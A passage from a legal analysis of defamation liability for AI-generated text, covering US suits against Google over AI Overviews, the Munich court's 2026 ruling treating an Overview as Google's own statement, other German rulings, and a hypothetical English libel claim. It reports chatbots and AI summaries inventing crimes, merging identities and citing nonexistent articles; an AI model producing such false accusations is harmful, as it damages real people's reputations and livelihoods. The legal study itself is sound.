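Adams also let Starbuck rely on output from a Google tool that described the tool as deliberately engineered to harm people whose politics Google's executives dislike. She called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery. The output has the same defect as the user count, since a model's description of its own design is no more reliable than the rest of its output.

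*Keene v. Google*, the Illinois case in which a judge let part of a claim proceed in September 2026, may be a clearer test of notice. James Keene's story as an FBI operative became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June, and he alleges that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. On 15 June 2026, he says, an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence and named the town where he was supposedly imprisoned. Keene must also prove actual malice, but he does not need a broad view of notice for that statement, because it repeats what he had complained about a year earlier. His amended complaint of 14 October adds new descriptions, such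 as "successful drug/gun dealer", and the breadth of notice would matter for those. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports that Google argued in January that its disclaimers stop ordinary users from taking the Overviews as fact. The judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

### A company that lost customers

Wolf River Electric is a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota. Around 2 September 2024, its employees found an AI Overview stating that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales. The attorney general had never sued it. The company's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC vs. Google LLC* (2025), brought in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, goes through the four pages that the Overview cited. None reported such a lawsuit. Two, a press release from the attorney general and a local news story, concerned a real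 case against other solar companies and did not mention Wolf River. The other two were a newspaper article about hidden solar fees and a customer review. Google's system had apparently combined material about Wolf River with material about a lawsuit against its competitors, much as Bing had combined information about two men called Battle.

When people typed the company's name into the search box, Google suggested adding words such as "lawsuit" and "settlement", and those searches brought up further versions of the story. Some Overviews advised readers to contact the attorney general, and Wolf River alleges that several customers did. A warning that generative AI is experimental appeared only after a reader clicked "Show more".

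Wolf River lists four customers it lost between 3 and 11 March 2025. One cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had assured them that the story was false. A non-profit organisation dropped a solar project and a lighting project worth about $174,000 together. The four customers' deals total roughly $390,000 in revenue, not profit. The company lost $24.7 million in 2024 alone, according to a letter served with the complaint, and in June 2025 it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. To recover anything near those sums, Wolf River will have to show that the Overviews also drove away many customers who never gave a reason.

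Much of the case so far has been about which court should hear it. Google moved it to federal court on 9 June 2025. According to Volokh's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), defendants of Google's size usually prefer federal courts, partly because they fear local bias and partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily. A defendant must move a case within 30 days of learning that it qualifies for federal court, which here required more than $75,000 to be at stake. Google argued that the letter was not definite enough to start the 30 days. Judge Jeffrey Bryan disagreed, because the letter, which Google had received on 14 March, stated a loss of $24.7 million. On 9 January 2026 he sent the case back to Minnesota state court. No decision on the merits had been reported by early December.

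Volokh thinks Wolf River has a considerably stronger case than earlier claimants because it does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. A private claimant generally needs to prove only negligence. Unlike Riehl, the people who read the Overviews were deciding whether to spend tens of thousands of dollars and had no document that contradicted what they read, and some of them acted on it. Wolf River, unlike Walters, can also propose a simple precaution, which is to check that a page cited for a lawsuit against a company names that company. Two of the four cited pages would have failed this check.

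Minnesota law complicates this advantage. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a company suing a media defendant must prove actual malice if the statement concerned a matter of legitimate public interest, while a private individual has to prove only negligence. If the court treats Google as a media defendant, Wolf River might face the same burden as Starbuck, and notice would become central to its claim. But four of its officers, whom some of the Overviews named, are also suing, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, a repost of an article by Volokh.

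Notice could also affect damages. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private claimant who proves only negligence in a case involving a matter of public concern can recover actual losses, but not presumed or punitive damages. Wolf River's letter demanded presumed damages as well. To get them, the company may have to show that Google knew the statements were false, and the lawsuit had already given Google notice of any that the Overviews repeated after March 2025.

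### Answering complaints or not looking

Once a public figure has complained, each repetition of the statement is possible evidence of actual malice, and so is a refusal to retract it. A developer therefore gains from making complaints easy to send, reading them quickly and being able to stop a known falsehood. If it stops the falsehood within days, the public figure has few repetitions to complain of and little evidence that anyone was reckless.

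A company benefits from a complaint channel only if it can fix the problems people report. Sonnenberg replied to Starbuck's post the same day but could not help him. By Keene's account, Google apologised to him, but the statement about a life sentence later reappeared. Both responses created evidence that Google knew about the problem, and neither solved it. A complaint channel that leads to no fix may leave a company worse off in court than having no channel.

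Correcting a model's falsehood is harder than deleting an article, because the model can state it differently each time. One Overview dated the lawsuit against Wolf River to 2022, another to March 2024, and a third described settlements that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. A filter for one of those sentences would have missed the others. Blocking the company's name would have stopped all three, but also every true statement that named the company. The developer of an open model such as Gemma also cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

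Complaints can also be false. A contractor that the attorney general really has sued could send the same letter as Wolf River. The developer can check court records in that case, but it may be unable to check an accusation about something that happened in private. The developer loses very little by suppressing the statement, so it will be tempted to believe whoever complains.

If malice must be proved in the people responsible, a company might instead try to avoid knowing about falsehoods by sending complaints to a department with no power over the model, keeping few records and never searching for variants of a reported falsehood. This is a poor strategy against people who have already complained, because they choose whom to write to, as Starbuck did when he tagged Google's chief executive. Adams was also unwilling to treat the legal department as separate from the rest of the company. The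 Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a failure to investigate is not reckless in itself, but in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) it treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. Against a private claimant, ignoring complaints would look like ordinary negligence.

A developer has more to gain from avoiding tests on real names before a complaint arrives than after one. Suppose it tests its model on the names of 10,000 real people and finds invented crimes for 200 of them. If it releases the model without correcting those falsehoods, a claimant can prove that it knew about them without having sent a letter. A developer that tests only on fictional names learns a general error rate, which the court in *Walters* treated as insufficient for malice. Private claimants give developers some incentive to test on real names, because they can argue that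 a careful company would have done so. That incentive is probably weak, since few private people ever learn what a chatbot has told others about them. Testing on real names makes a developer safer only if it can correct what it finds before release.

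## The Munich publishers' case: an AI summary treated as Google's own statement

Two Munich publishers complained, much as Wolf River Electric did, that a Google AI Overview had blamed them for what other companies had done. They sought an injunction rather than damages, so they did not have to prove fault or name lost customers. Munich Regional Court I granted most of their requests on 28 May 2026, less than four months after their lawyers first wrote to Google. It held that the Overview was Google's own statement.

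### Two searches and a letter

The first claimant, a publishing house with twelve brands, appears online as Verlagshaus24. The second, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. According to the published judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) when someone typed "Verlagshaus24".

On 20 January 2026 a search for the two words together produced an Overview that began, in the English translation of the judgment, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices" (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). It continued with accusations that the company lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid, ignored letters and changed its name to avoid being traced. It ended with advice, such as not paying unjustified demands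 and finding a specialist lawyer.

A second search on 26 January produced a different text to the same effect. It also began with "Yes", gave an unrelated company's name as another name for Verlagshaus24, and described unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many customers could not remember. Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another business and did not mention the publishers.

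On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter, also by email, demanding that it sign an undertaking to stop, with a penalty for any breach. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still returned largely similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February, and by the time of the judgment different Overviews were appearing.

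Google would not admit that the Overviews had appeared. The court accepted emails with the Overviews attached and a printout of the whole results page from 10 February. The publishers had three similar texts over three weeks, which made their evidence much harder to dismiss than that of Walters and Riehl, who could not reproduce ChatGPT's error even a day later.

The injunction bars Google from asserting or spreading eight statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary in the form used in the Overviews. The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach and can also order its managers detained.

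The court refused two requests. One concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a debt-collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement did not address it. The other request concerned a claim that they sold subscriptions by dubious means and collected debts. The court found no such statement in either Overview and treated it as a conclusion that readers might draw. This looks like an oversight, since the first Overview, as reproduced in LG München I, ends by telling readers to be extremely careful because this is a known scheme that does both.

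### Direct and indirect infringers

Section 1004 of the German Civil Code lets a person demand that someone stop infringing their rights, whether or not the infringer was at fault. Courts apply it to reputation as well as property, and companies can rely on it. Courts distinguish direct infringers, who cause the harm by their own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a false report, from indirect infringers, who willingly contribute to harm that somebody else causes.

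German courts have treated ordinary search engines as indirect infringers for the pages they list, which means they have to act only after receiving specific notice of an infringement that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that it could be liable at most as an indirect infringer, and that the publishers' letter did not meet this standard for notice. It said that it had no way of knowing whether the publishers were connected to the other companies, and that the letter did not explain why the remaining accusations were untrue. This defence might well have succeeded under the rule for indirect infringers.

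A search engine operator becomes a direct infringer when it adopts other people's content as its own. The test is whether a reasonable average user, looking at everything on the screen, would think the operator had taken responsibility for the content. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has told lower courts to be cautious about finding that an operator has adopted content in this way.

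The Munich court treated the Overview as Google's own statement, partly because of how it was written. Ordinary search results show links and short extracts. The Overview instead answered the question with "Yes", sorted the accusations under its own headings and gave advice. None of the linked pages had that structure.

The court gave more weight to claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or reported that they kept switching between those names. The law firm's article was listed first among the sources although it had nothing to do with the publishers, and the court thought an ordinary search was unlikely to have put it there.

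Google was also responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Although the user had asked about a scam, Google's own search box had suggested the word. A 2025 Munich copyright judgment deals with the user's role more directly (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Under that judgment, the operator of a language model is liable for infringing output. Responsibility can pass to a user who provokes the output, but a simple prompt is not enough. On that approach, the American argument that a chatbot's output depends entirely on its users' instructions would fail for most ordinary questions.

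### Search results and autocomplete

Both sides relied on two earlier rulings of the Federal Court of Justice, and the Munich court had to explain why neither protected Google.

In the first, from 2018, the Federal Court refused to make search engines check pages before listing them. It reasoned that people need search engines to find their way through the mass of data online, and that a general duty to check would threaten the search engines' existence. A search engine also has no contact with the authors of the pages and so cannot investigate what they wrote.

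The Munich court thought that neither reason applied to an Overview. Google can check a text that its own system has composed, at least against the pages it came from. People also don't need Overviews to use the internet, since the list of links already makes the data manageable. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but they offered no evidence. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno's commentary on the ruling, sums up the reasoning: "Take away the indispensability, and the privilege falls with it." The argument assumes that the links remain available. If AI answers replaced them altogether, Google could argue more plausibly that people need the answers.

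The second ruling, from 2013, is harder to distinguish. It concerned autocomplete, the feature that suggests search terms. The Federal Court held that Google was in principle responsible for the suggestions because its own program produced them, but that it normally had to act only once it knew of a possible infringement. The Munich court reasoned that an Overview goes well beyond autocomplete because it formulates an answer rather than completing a question. This distinction has some merit. A worried customer might type "Verlagshaus24 scam" without believing it, while an Overview that begins with "Yes" states that the suspicion is correct. But Google's software generates both texts, so an appeal court could agree that an Overview is Google's own content and still require notice before Google has to act.

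The court's last argument was that if an Overview counted as a mere search result, nobody would have to stop a damaging statement that took some work to disprove. The publishers could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never accused them of anything. Google would have to act only on obvious falsehoods, and a false connection between two companies is rarely obvious to an outsider. This may be the court's most persuasive reason, because it applies whenever a system combines harmless pages into a harmful claim.

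### The hosting exemption, source links and warnings

The court held that the hosting exemption in article 6 of the Digital Services Act did not protect Google, because Google was not acting merely as a host. Google's own system, not a third party, had produced the statement that the publishers belonged to a group of fraudulent companies.

Even if the exemption had applied, it might not have protected Google from an injunction. Article 6(4) allows national courts to order a service to end or prevent an infringement, and the Munich court read this as covering injunctions like the one the publishers wanted. Whether generated text falls under the exemption will matter more in claims for damages, because a host that does not know about unlawful content is normally not liable for damages. The EU's AI Act did not change the outcome either. It gives people in the publishers' position only a right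 to complain to a regulator, in addition to their rights under national law.

Google also argued that the links showed users that the Overview was based on other people's pages, and that users knew not to trust AI blindly and to check what it said. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a statement does not become lawful just because further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, where some people read only the front page. If a headline makes a complete statement, the publisher is liable for it even when the article inside corrects it. The Overview also made a complete statement, and nothing in its text suggested that it might be unreliable.

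The court added that Google's argument undermined its own product. An Overview is supposed to save people from opening the links, and it would lose much of its value if everyone knew they had to open them all anyway.

In *Walters*, Judge Cason in Georgia had reached the opposite result by asking what a reader in Riehl's position would have believed, whereas the Munich court asked about ordinary users in a hurry. The Munich court did not have to consider a prominent warning, because Google had placed its explanations behind a menu symbol next to the Overview. A sentence such as "AI can make mistakes" at the top of the text might therefore still make a difference, but probably a small one, because the court's point about the product's usefulness applies equally to an Overview with a warning. A developer that relies mainly on disclaimers has a much weaker defence in Munich than in Georgia.

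### What Google could have checked

The court said twice that Google could compare an Overview with the pages behind it without contacting their authors. This seems realistic, since a program that checked whether the law firm's article mentioned Verlagshaus24 would have found that it did not, and Google could then have left out the claims that came from the article. Wolf River can propose almost the same check in Minnesota.

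The court left open when Google has to make the comparison. It remarked that Google might have to do so only after someone has pointed out a possible infringement, but it did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form and Google still had not compared the texts. The court did reject the idea that Google need only respond to obvious infringements. The law firm Grünecker suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that this may eventually matter more to search companies than whose statement an Overview is.

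A developer has a reason to check answers before anyone sees them if it is liable from the first false answer. If liability begins only with notice, the developer can wait for complaints, though it must then investigate each one properly. The difference is smaller for injunctions because German claimants usually send a warning before suing. A claimant who sues without warning may have to pay the legal costs if the defendant gives in immediately.

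Checking the Overview against its sources would not have protected Google from liability for every sentence. Google produced real customer reviews that complained about paid subscriptions that never arrived, unjustified reminders and poor service, and forum posts that mentioned changes of name. But German law required Google to prove the factual accusations that damaged the publishers' reputation, and the court found that reviews by unknown people did not prove them. Google also could not claim that it was only passing the reviews on, because the Overview made statements that the reviews did not contain in that form.

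This limits what grounding can achieve under German law. An answer can match its sources and still be unlawful if the sources are wrong or nobody can prove them right. Google might have done better if the Overview had said that some customers complained on review sites about late deliveries, which was closer to what the pages contained. The accountant would have an easier case than the publishers, because no page supports the conviction the chatbot invented.

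The court treated two of the accusations, the dubious business practices and the "subscription traps", as opinions, which the German constitution protects even when they are harsh or unreasonable. Google lost on these too, mainly because they had no basis in true facts. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than a human author's, because the opinions came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction, and because offering AI search was primarily a commercial activity. In the United States, by contrast, companies have won constitutional protection for automated search results.

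Finally, Google argued that there was nothing left to forbid, since the old texts no longer appeared. Under German law, however, one infringement normally creates a presumption that another will follow, and the usual way to remove that presumption is to sign an undertaking not to repeat the infringement, with a penalty for breach. Google had not signed one, and it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same statements again. Few developers of generative models could rule that out. A developer that signs risks paying the penalty whenever its model repeats the falsehood, so it may prefer to block the company's name altogether.

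### Hamburg, Frankfurt and Berlin

Eight months earlier, Hamburg Regional Court had held a developer responsible for a chatbot's statement. On 6 August 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, an association that runs political campaigns. Grok's post attributed a high share of Campact's funding to the federal budget and cited a news programme and parliamentary reports as sources. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

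The order of 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025), gives only brief reasons. The judges did not think users discount a statement because an AI wrote it. They reasoned that users would trust Grok's answers more because Grok described them as based on facts. They also found that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on its account. A developer that advertises its chatbot as truthful may therefore find it harder to argue that nobody took the output seriously.

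The Hamburg order supports the Munich ruling less than it first appears to. xAI had the burden of proving the claim and an opportunity to respond, but it submitted nothing on the facts, so no one contested the court's reasoning. Grok's answer also appeared on a public account that xAI ran, where anyone could still read it weeks later. A private chat like the business owner's looks less like a publication by the company, though the Munich Overviews also appeared only to people who searched. The Hamburg reasoning is a better fit for a chatbot that answers from its training, because it relied only on how xAI presented the statement. The Munich court's argument about checking does not fit that situation well, since there are no linked pages to compare with the answer.

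On 10 September 2025, Frankfurt Regional Court rejected an application by a group of doctors who objected to an Overview about penis enlargement. The Overview stated that surgeons sever a hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. It had not accused the doctors of anything, so they relied on competition law and argued that Google was abusing its dominant position. According to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the court thought it possible that false information in an Overview could unreasonably obstruct other businesses.

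Reports differ slightly on the reason. heise reports that the statement was false but not serious enough in its context, while PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* quotes the court as finding the text "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. In both accounts, the court left open whether the Overview was Google's own statement. The legal route it described is also of little use against most developers, because it depends on the summary provider's market power.

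Berlin Regional Court II took a view much closer to Google's on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. A company in a perfume group had objected that Google's AI Overviews and its search chatbot, AI Mode, named the company's trademarks when users asked for cheap imitations. The court held in LG Berlin II (2026) that Google had not used the trademarks itself. It said that a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI only summarises search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own, so Google had no need to distance itself from the text. It also considered that Google did not steer the content, because the content depended on what third parties had published.

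The two courts could both be right about the outcome. The Berlin case was a trademark case, so the issue was whether a company had used a sign in its own commercial communication. The websites did compare the perfumes with their imitations, and the claimant did not allege that the AI had invented anything. But the courts disagree about what users think they are reading and about who controls the text, and both points matter in a defamation case. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because treating every generated answer as the company's own statement could lead the company to remove too much.

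Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging on liability. He relies on rulings from Munich, Hamburg and Frankfurt, and on a decision of 12 May 2026 in which the appeal court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law. That seems too strong, because the Frankfurt court left the main question open and the Berlin court disagreed with the Munich court about what users understand.

### An interim order from a first-instance court

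Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No report of an appeal decision had appeared by early December. In Germany, an application for an interim injunction can go no higher than the regional appeal court, so the Federal Court of Justice could consider the publishers' claim only if they also brought full proceedings. The Federal Court may consider some of the same questions sooner in the Hamm case, because the judges there allowed an appeal to it.

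The proceedings were interim, so both sides only had to make their facts credible, using documents and sworn statements, and the court did not hear full evidence. It treated the accusations as untrue for the purposes of the application. Full proceedings could produce different findings, particularly on the accusations that resembled the customer reviews.

The court also did not decide whether Google owes the publishers any money. To get damages, they would have to prove intent or negligence, as well as their loss. A German judge would then have to ask, as Cason did in Georgia, what a careful developer would have done. The Munich court's remarks suggest that a careful developer would have compared the text with its sources, at least after 2 February, when Google knew about the complaint and had the pages. Negligence before that date would be harder to show.

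Courts in other EU countries may reach different results. The Digital Services Act applies throughout the EU, so the Munich court's reasons for refusing the hosting exemption could persuade judges elsewhere, but would not bind them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the exemption for every member state. The distinction between direct and indirect infringers, the burden of proof and the right to an injunction without fault come from German law, so a claimant in France or Spain would have to rely on local rules.

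## A chatbot libel claim taken step by step through English law

No English court has decided whether a developer is liable for a libel that its model generated. *AI liability in defamation Part II* (UK Human Rights Blog, November 2025) reported no such judgment anywhere in the UK. Tedone still treated the main question as open in July 2026, and no ruling had appeared by early December. Both sides would therefore have to argue from two statutes and from older cases about search engines and website hosts.

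Suppose that the accountant and the business owner both work in Leeds, and that she sues the chatbot's developer, a foreign company, in the High Court, which agrees to hear the claim. She must show that the developer published the sentence saying she had been convicted of fraud and that it seriously harmed her reputation. If she succeeds, the developer is liable unless it proves a defence.

### Did the developer publish the sentence?

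The developer would probably begin with *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation*, a case about Google's search snippets. The claimant sold distance-learning courses, including one called Train2Game. A forum user had started a thread titled "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger", and a Google search for the course displayed those words. The judge, Eady (2009), held that a publisher at common law must have "a degree of awareness or at least an assumption of general responsibility". He found that Google had only facilitated the publication, because its software produced the snippet without human involvement and the user chose the search terms. He compared Google with the compiler of a library catalogue, who can be liable for repeating an allegation quoted from a book. The difference was that the compiler chose the quotation, while nobody at Google had chosen the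 snippet.

Both of Eady's reasons apply to a chatbot, since the business owner typed the question and no employee of the developer saw the sentence about the accountant. But his test also covers a company that assumes general responsibility for what it issues. Eady quoted an 1899 judgment under which a printer who intends to publish cannot use his ignorance of the contents as a defence. A developer intends its model to answer questions, trains it to answer them in a certain way and offers the answers under its own brand.

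The snippet also repeated a forum user's words, and the claimant had already won a default judgment against the forum's operator. The accountant has nobody else to sue. If the developer did not publish the sentence, nobody did, even though the business owner read it and acted on it. The accountant has a better argument than the developer, and Eady's decision would not bind another High Court judge. A developer whose system had merged two real people, as Bing did with the two Battles, would be closer to Google's position in 2009.

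If the court treated the developer as a facilitator, the developer could still become a publisher after a complaint. In *Godfrey v Demon Internet* (1999), an internet provider received a fax about a defamatory post, left the post on its servers and became liable for it. Eady refused to apply that rule to search. Google could block particular web addresses, but it could not "press a button" to stop the words from reappearing, and blocking the words themselves would have hidden lawful pages. When Google tested this by searching for "train", "game" and "scam" together, only the first of the ten results concerned the claimant.

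The Court of Appeal took a stricter view of hosts in *Tamiz v Google* (2013), a case about comments on a blog that Google hosted. It compared Google to the owner of a noticeboard. If Google knew of the comments and left them up after it had had reasonable time to act, a court could infer that it had made itself responsible for them. A chatbot developer can filter answers that link the accountant's name with fraud, so its power to act lies somewhere between these cases. She would therefore have a good argument for liability after a complaint, even if her claim over the first answer failed.

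### Would a warning change the meaning?

The court would next decide what the words meant to an ordinary reasonable reader, reading the publication as a whole. Lawyers call this reading the "bane and antidote" together, a phrase Tolen uses in *AI hallucinations*. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a tabloid had printed pornographic photographs bearing the faces of two soap-opera actors. The article explained that somebody else had made the pictures without the actors' consent. The actors lost because the House of Lords assumed that an ordinary reader would read the article.

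The English rule is more generous to publishers than the German rule on false headlines. A developer in London could insist that the court read the warning under the text box together with the answer. But anyone who read the tabloid's article would learn that those particular pictures were fake, whereas the business owner can't learn from "AI can make mistakes" that the conviction is invented, so the accountant should win this point too. Tolen suggests that developers could train a model to add caveats as a cautious journalist would. A caveat such as "no court record confirms this" would help much more than a standing warning, though a developer that could add it reliably could usually leave out the accusation instead.

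### One reader at a time

The claimant must next show serious harm, and this requirement is the developer's best chance of winning. The Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that the threshold in section 1 of the *Defamation Act 2013* depends on the statement's actual effect as well as on how bad the words sound. A judge can infer that effect from the gravity of the accusation, the number and kind of readers and the claimant's situation. If each answer goes to one person, the developer will argue that each did little harm.

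There is no minimum number of readers. In *Dhir v Saddler* (2017), which concerned an accusation made to a church meeting, the judge thought that when a publication is small, the identity of the audience matters more than its size. The accountant's one known reader was a prospective client who believed the accusation and hired someone else. Fraud is also about the most damaging accusation an accountant can face. The developer would reply that one lost client is a modest loss, and that the accountant can now show the business owner that she has no conviction. Her case on this single answer is reasonable, but she could well lose.

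Her claim would be weaker if she sued through a company. Under section 1(2), a body that trades for profit must show serious financial loss, and one small client's fees would hardly qualify. Wolf River Electric, with its list of lost contracts, would have a much better chance of meeting that test.

Suppose fifty prospective clients asked about her over several months and the chatbot accused her of a crime each time. Wilson, Campbell and colleagues (2024) report in *Defamation Act 2013 a summary and overview 10 years on* that the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Banks v Cadwalladr* (2023) that each communication to a reader is a separate publication. If all fifty saw the same words, a judge could still consider the harm across the whole audience, as with a newspaper article's readers.

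A model rarely repeats itself so exactly. One answer might include a fraud conviction from 2019 and another a theft from a client, and the developer could argue that these are different statements, each of which must meet the threshold by itself. The Act's wording gives this argument some support, because sections 8 and 9 expressly extend to statements that are "substantially the same" but section 1 does not. The accountant would answer that libel depends on what readers understand, and that they learn the same thing from "convicted of fraud in 2019" and "found guilty of fraud". She is probably right about paraphrases, but she would have more trouble combining allegations of different crimes to meet the threshold, even though together they might ruin her.

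She also has to prove that the readers existed. Eady noted that English courts do not presume that anybody read words on the internet. The accountant knows of one reader, but Tolen points out that a developer may know exactly how often its product gave the defamatory answer. In English litigation each side must normally disclose documents that harm its own case, so the developer's logs could prove that the other forty-nine readers existed. If the logs instead show that there were none, the court might end the claim early because too little is at stake to justify the expense. In *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), the Court of Appeal stopped a claim partly because only five people in England had opened the relevant page.

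The time limit could also be a problem, because a claimant normally has only one year to sue. Under the Act's single publication rule, that year starts when the defendant first publishes a statement to the public, and later repetitions do not restart it. Tolen thinks a developer that first gave the answer more than a year earlier might have an arguable defence, even if the claimant had not known about it. That defence seems unlikely to work for a private chat, because an answer to one customer is hardly a publication "to the public", so each new private answer should start a new year. It is more plausible for a search summary that anyone can call up.

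### Defences written for other defendants

A developer that lost on harm would need a defence. The defence of truth would fail if the model had invented a conviction, and it can also fail when the facts are unclear, because the defendant bears the burden of proof. Simkins' *“Free software” activist wins libel claim over alleged responsibility for harassment campaign* (2026) describes a recent case, not involving AI, in which a couple accused a software engineer of harassing them through anonymous accounts. The couple pleaded truth, honest opinion and public interest, but all three defences failed for lack of evidence, and the engineer won £70,000. A developer whose model made the same accusation would probably have even less evidence.

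Repeating someone else's libel is no excuse, so a system that accurately summarised a malicious web page about the accountant would still expose its developer to liability, as in Munich. Summarising official sources is safer. The Act gives qualified privilege to fair and accurate summaries of documents that a court anywhere in the world makes available, if the subject is of public interest. In most cases only malice defeats this defence, so a summary can be lawful even if the allegations in the document are false. Frederick Riehl wanted a summary of a real legal complaint. An accurate summary of the court's copy could have been protected, but the invented complaint could not.

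The defence of honest opinion fails because a criminal conviction is a matter of fact. The defence would be weak even if the chatbot had only called the accountant untrustworthy. The statement must indicate the basis of the opinion. The defence also fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and nobody at the developer has any opinion of the accountant.

The public interest defence in section 4 looks more promising for the developer because it can protect a publisher that made an honest mistake, but the accountant still clearly has the better argument. The defendant must have reasonably believed that publishing "the statement complained of" was in the public interest. A newspaper can call the reporter and editor to explain why they ran the story. A developer can show only that it believed a question-answering chatbot was valuable, which is a belief about the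 product rather than the statement. One accountant's record also may not be a matter of public interest. The case would be closer if the claimant were a politician.

Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 protects careful distributors. The defendant must prove that it was not the statement's author, editor or commercial publisher, that it took reasonable care, and that it had no reason to believe that it was contributing to a defamatory publication. The Act exempts companies that only provide a system by which others retrieve or distribute a statement. The developer could claim that exemption, but its system also composed the statement. Even for search snippets, Eady found it hard to see how Google could meet the first condition if it was a publisher at all. OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT made things up helped it win in Georgia, but under the third condition a London claimant could cite them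 as evidence that the company had reason to expect libels. The developer could fairly reply that expecting errors in general is different from having reason to suspect this one.

Section 5 of the 2013 Act gives website operators a defence, but only if they can show that they did not post the statement themselves. A developer whose own system produced the answer will struggle to show that. Section 10 stops a court from hearing a claim against someone who was not the author, editor or publisher, unless suing one of those people is not reasonably practicable. Even if the court accepted that the developer was none of the three, section 10 would not help it much, because the accountant could not practicably sue an author who does not exist.

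The hosting exemption that Britain kept from EU law covers information that a user provides, so it applies to the user's question but not to the chatbot's answer. A recent ruling of the EU's Court of Justice suggests that the exemption is even narrower. According to London Freelance's *Google is liable as publisher of ‘AI’ output*, the court held on 16 June that, to qualify, a host must have neither knowledge nor control of the information, and that a service exercises control when its algorithm decides how and in what order content appears. British courts may consider that ruling but need not follow it.

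The developer could also appeal to freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Huq (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?*, argues that a developer should be able to rely on Article 10 even when a model chose the words. He draws on *Delfi v Estonia* (2015), in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted that liability for readers' comments interfered with a news portal's freedom of expression, but found the interference justified. Huq is writing about negligence claims and accepts that Article 10 is not a defence in itself. In a libel case, a judge would weigh the developer's freedom of expression against the accountant's right to her reputation. The developer's side would carry little weight here, because nobody benefits from being told about an invented conviction.

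### Strict liability at a high price

Most of these defences fit a developer badly, and liability is strict, so the developer is exposed to liability once the accountant proves serious harm. If she cannot prove that harm, her claim fails even if she can show that the developer was careless.

The accountant may never get that far, because the losing side normally pays most of the winner's costs. When Rebekah Vardy lost her libel claim against Coleen Rooney in 2022, the judge ordered her to pay 90% of Rooney's costs, and Rooney's bill came to more than £1.8 million. That case was unusually expensive, but even a small fraction of that bill would exceed what the accountant lost. A developer has much less to fear from her than from a wealthy claimant with many readers.

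The developer can limit the cost further by making an offer of amends under the 1996 Act, which consists of a correction, an apology, compensation and costs. A judge fixes the compensation if the parties cannot agree, and courts have reduced awards by as much as half for a prompt offer. If the accountant refuses the offer, the developer can rely on it as a defence, unless she proves that the developer knew or had reason to believe that the statement referred to her and was both false and defamatory. She would struggle to prove that for a first hallucination, but might be able to for one that came after she had complained. English law therefore gives developers a reason to respond quickly to complaints, although they can be liable without notice. A developer with chat logs could also send the correction to the people who received the false answer, which a newspaper can rarely do.

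### Walters in London

Mark Walters would probably have lost in England too. Tedone thinks that a claimant would struggle to prove serious harm when the only reader did not believe the statement, and Walters had testified that he was not claiming to have been harmed. An English judge would not have asked whether he was a public figure or whether OpenAI had taken as much care as its competitors, so OpenAI's expert evidence on its efforts to reduce hallucinations would have been mostly irrelevant.

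The difference would have mattered if Riehl had believed the story and told the foundation's members that Walters was an embezzler. In Georgia, Walters would still have had to prove actual malice. In England, he could have proved serious harm by calling a few members as witnesses, and OpenAI would then have needed one of the defences above. Riehl would have been liable for what he told the members, but Walters could have sued him and still brought a claim against OpenAI.

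### Claims that might have tested these points

Paul Tweed, a libel lawyer in Belfast, was preparing a group action against companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon, according to UK Human Rights Blog. He planned to argue that chatbot output is new material and so falls outside the protection for website operators. This argument is strong on the wording of section 5. The action would also cover the use of books and other works in training and the sale of fake AI-written biographies. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in February 2025, Tweed gave the example of Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley and cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article to support it. Tweed also asked Parliament to legislate.

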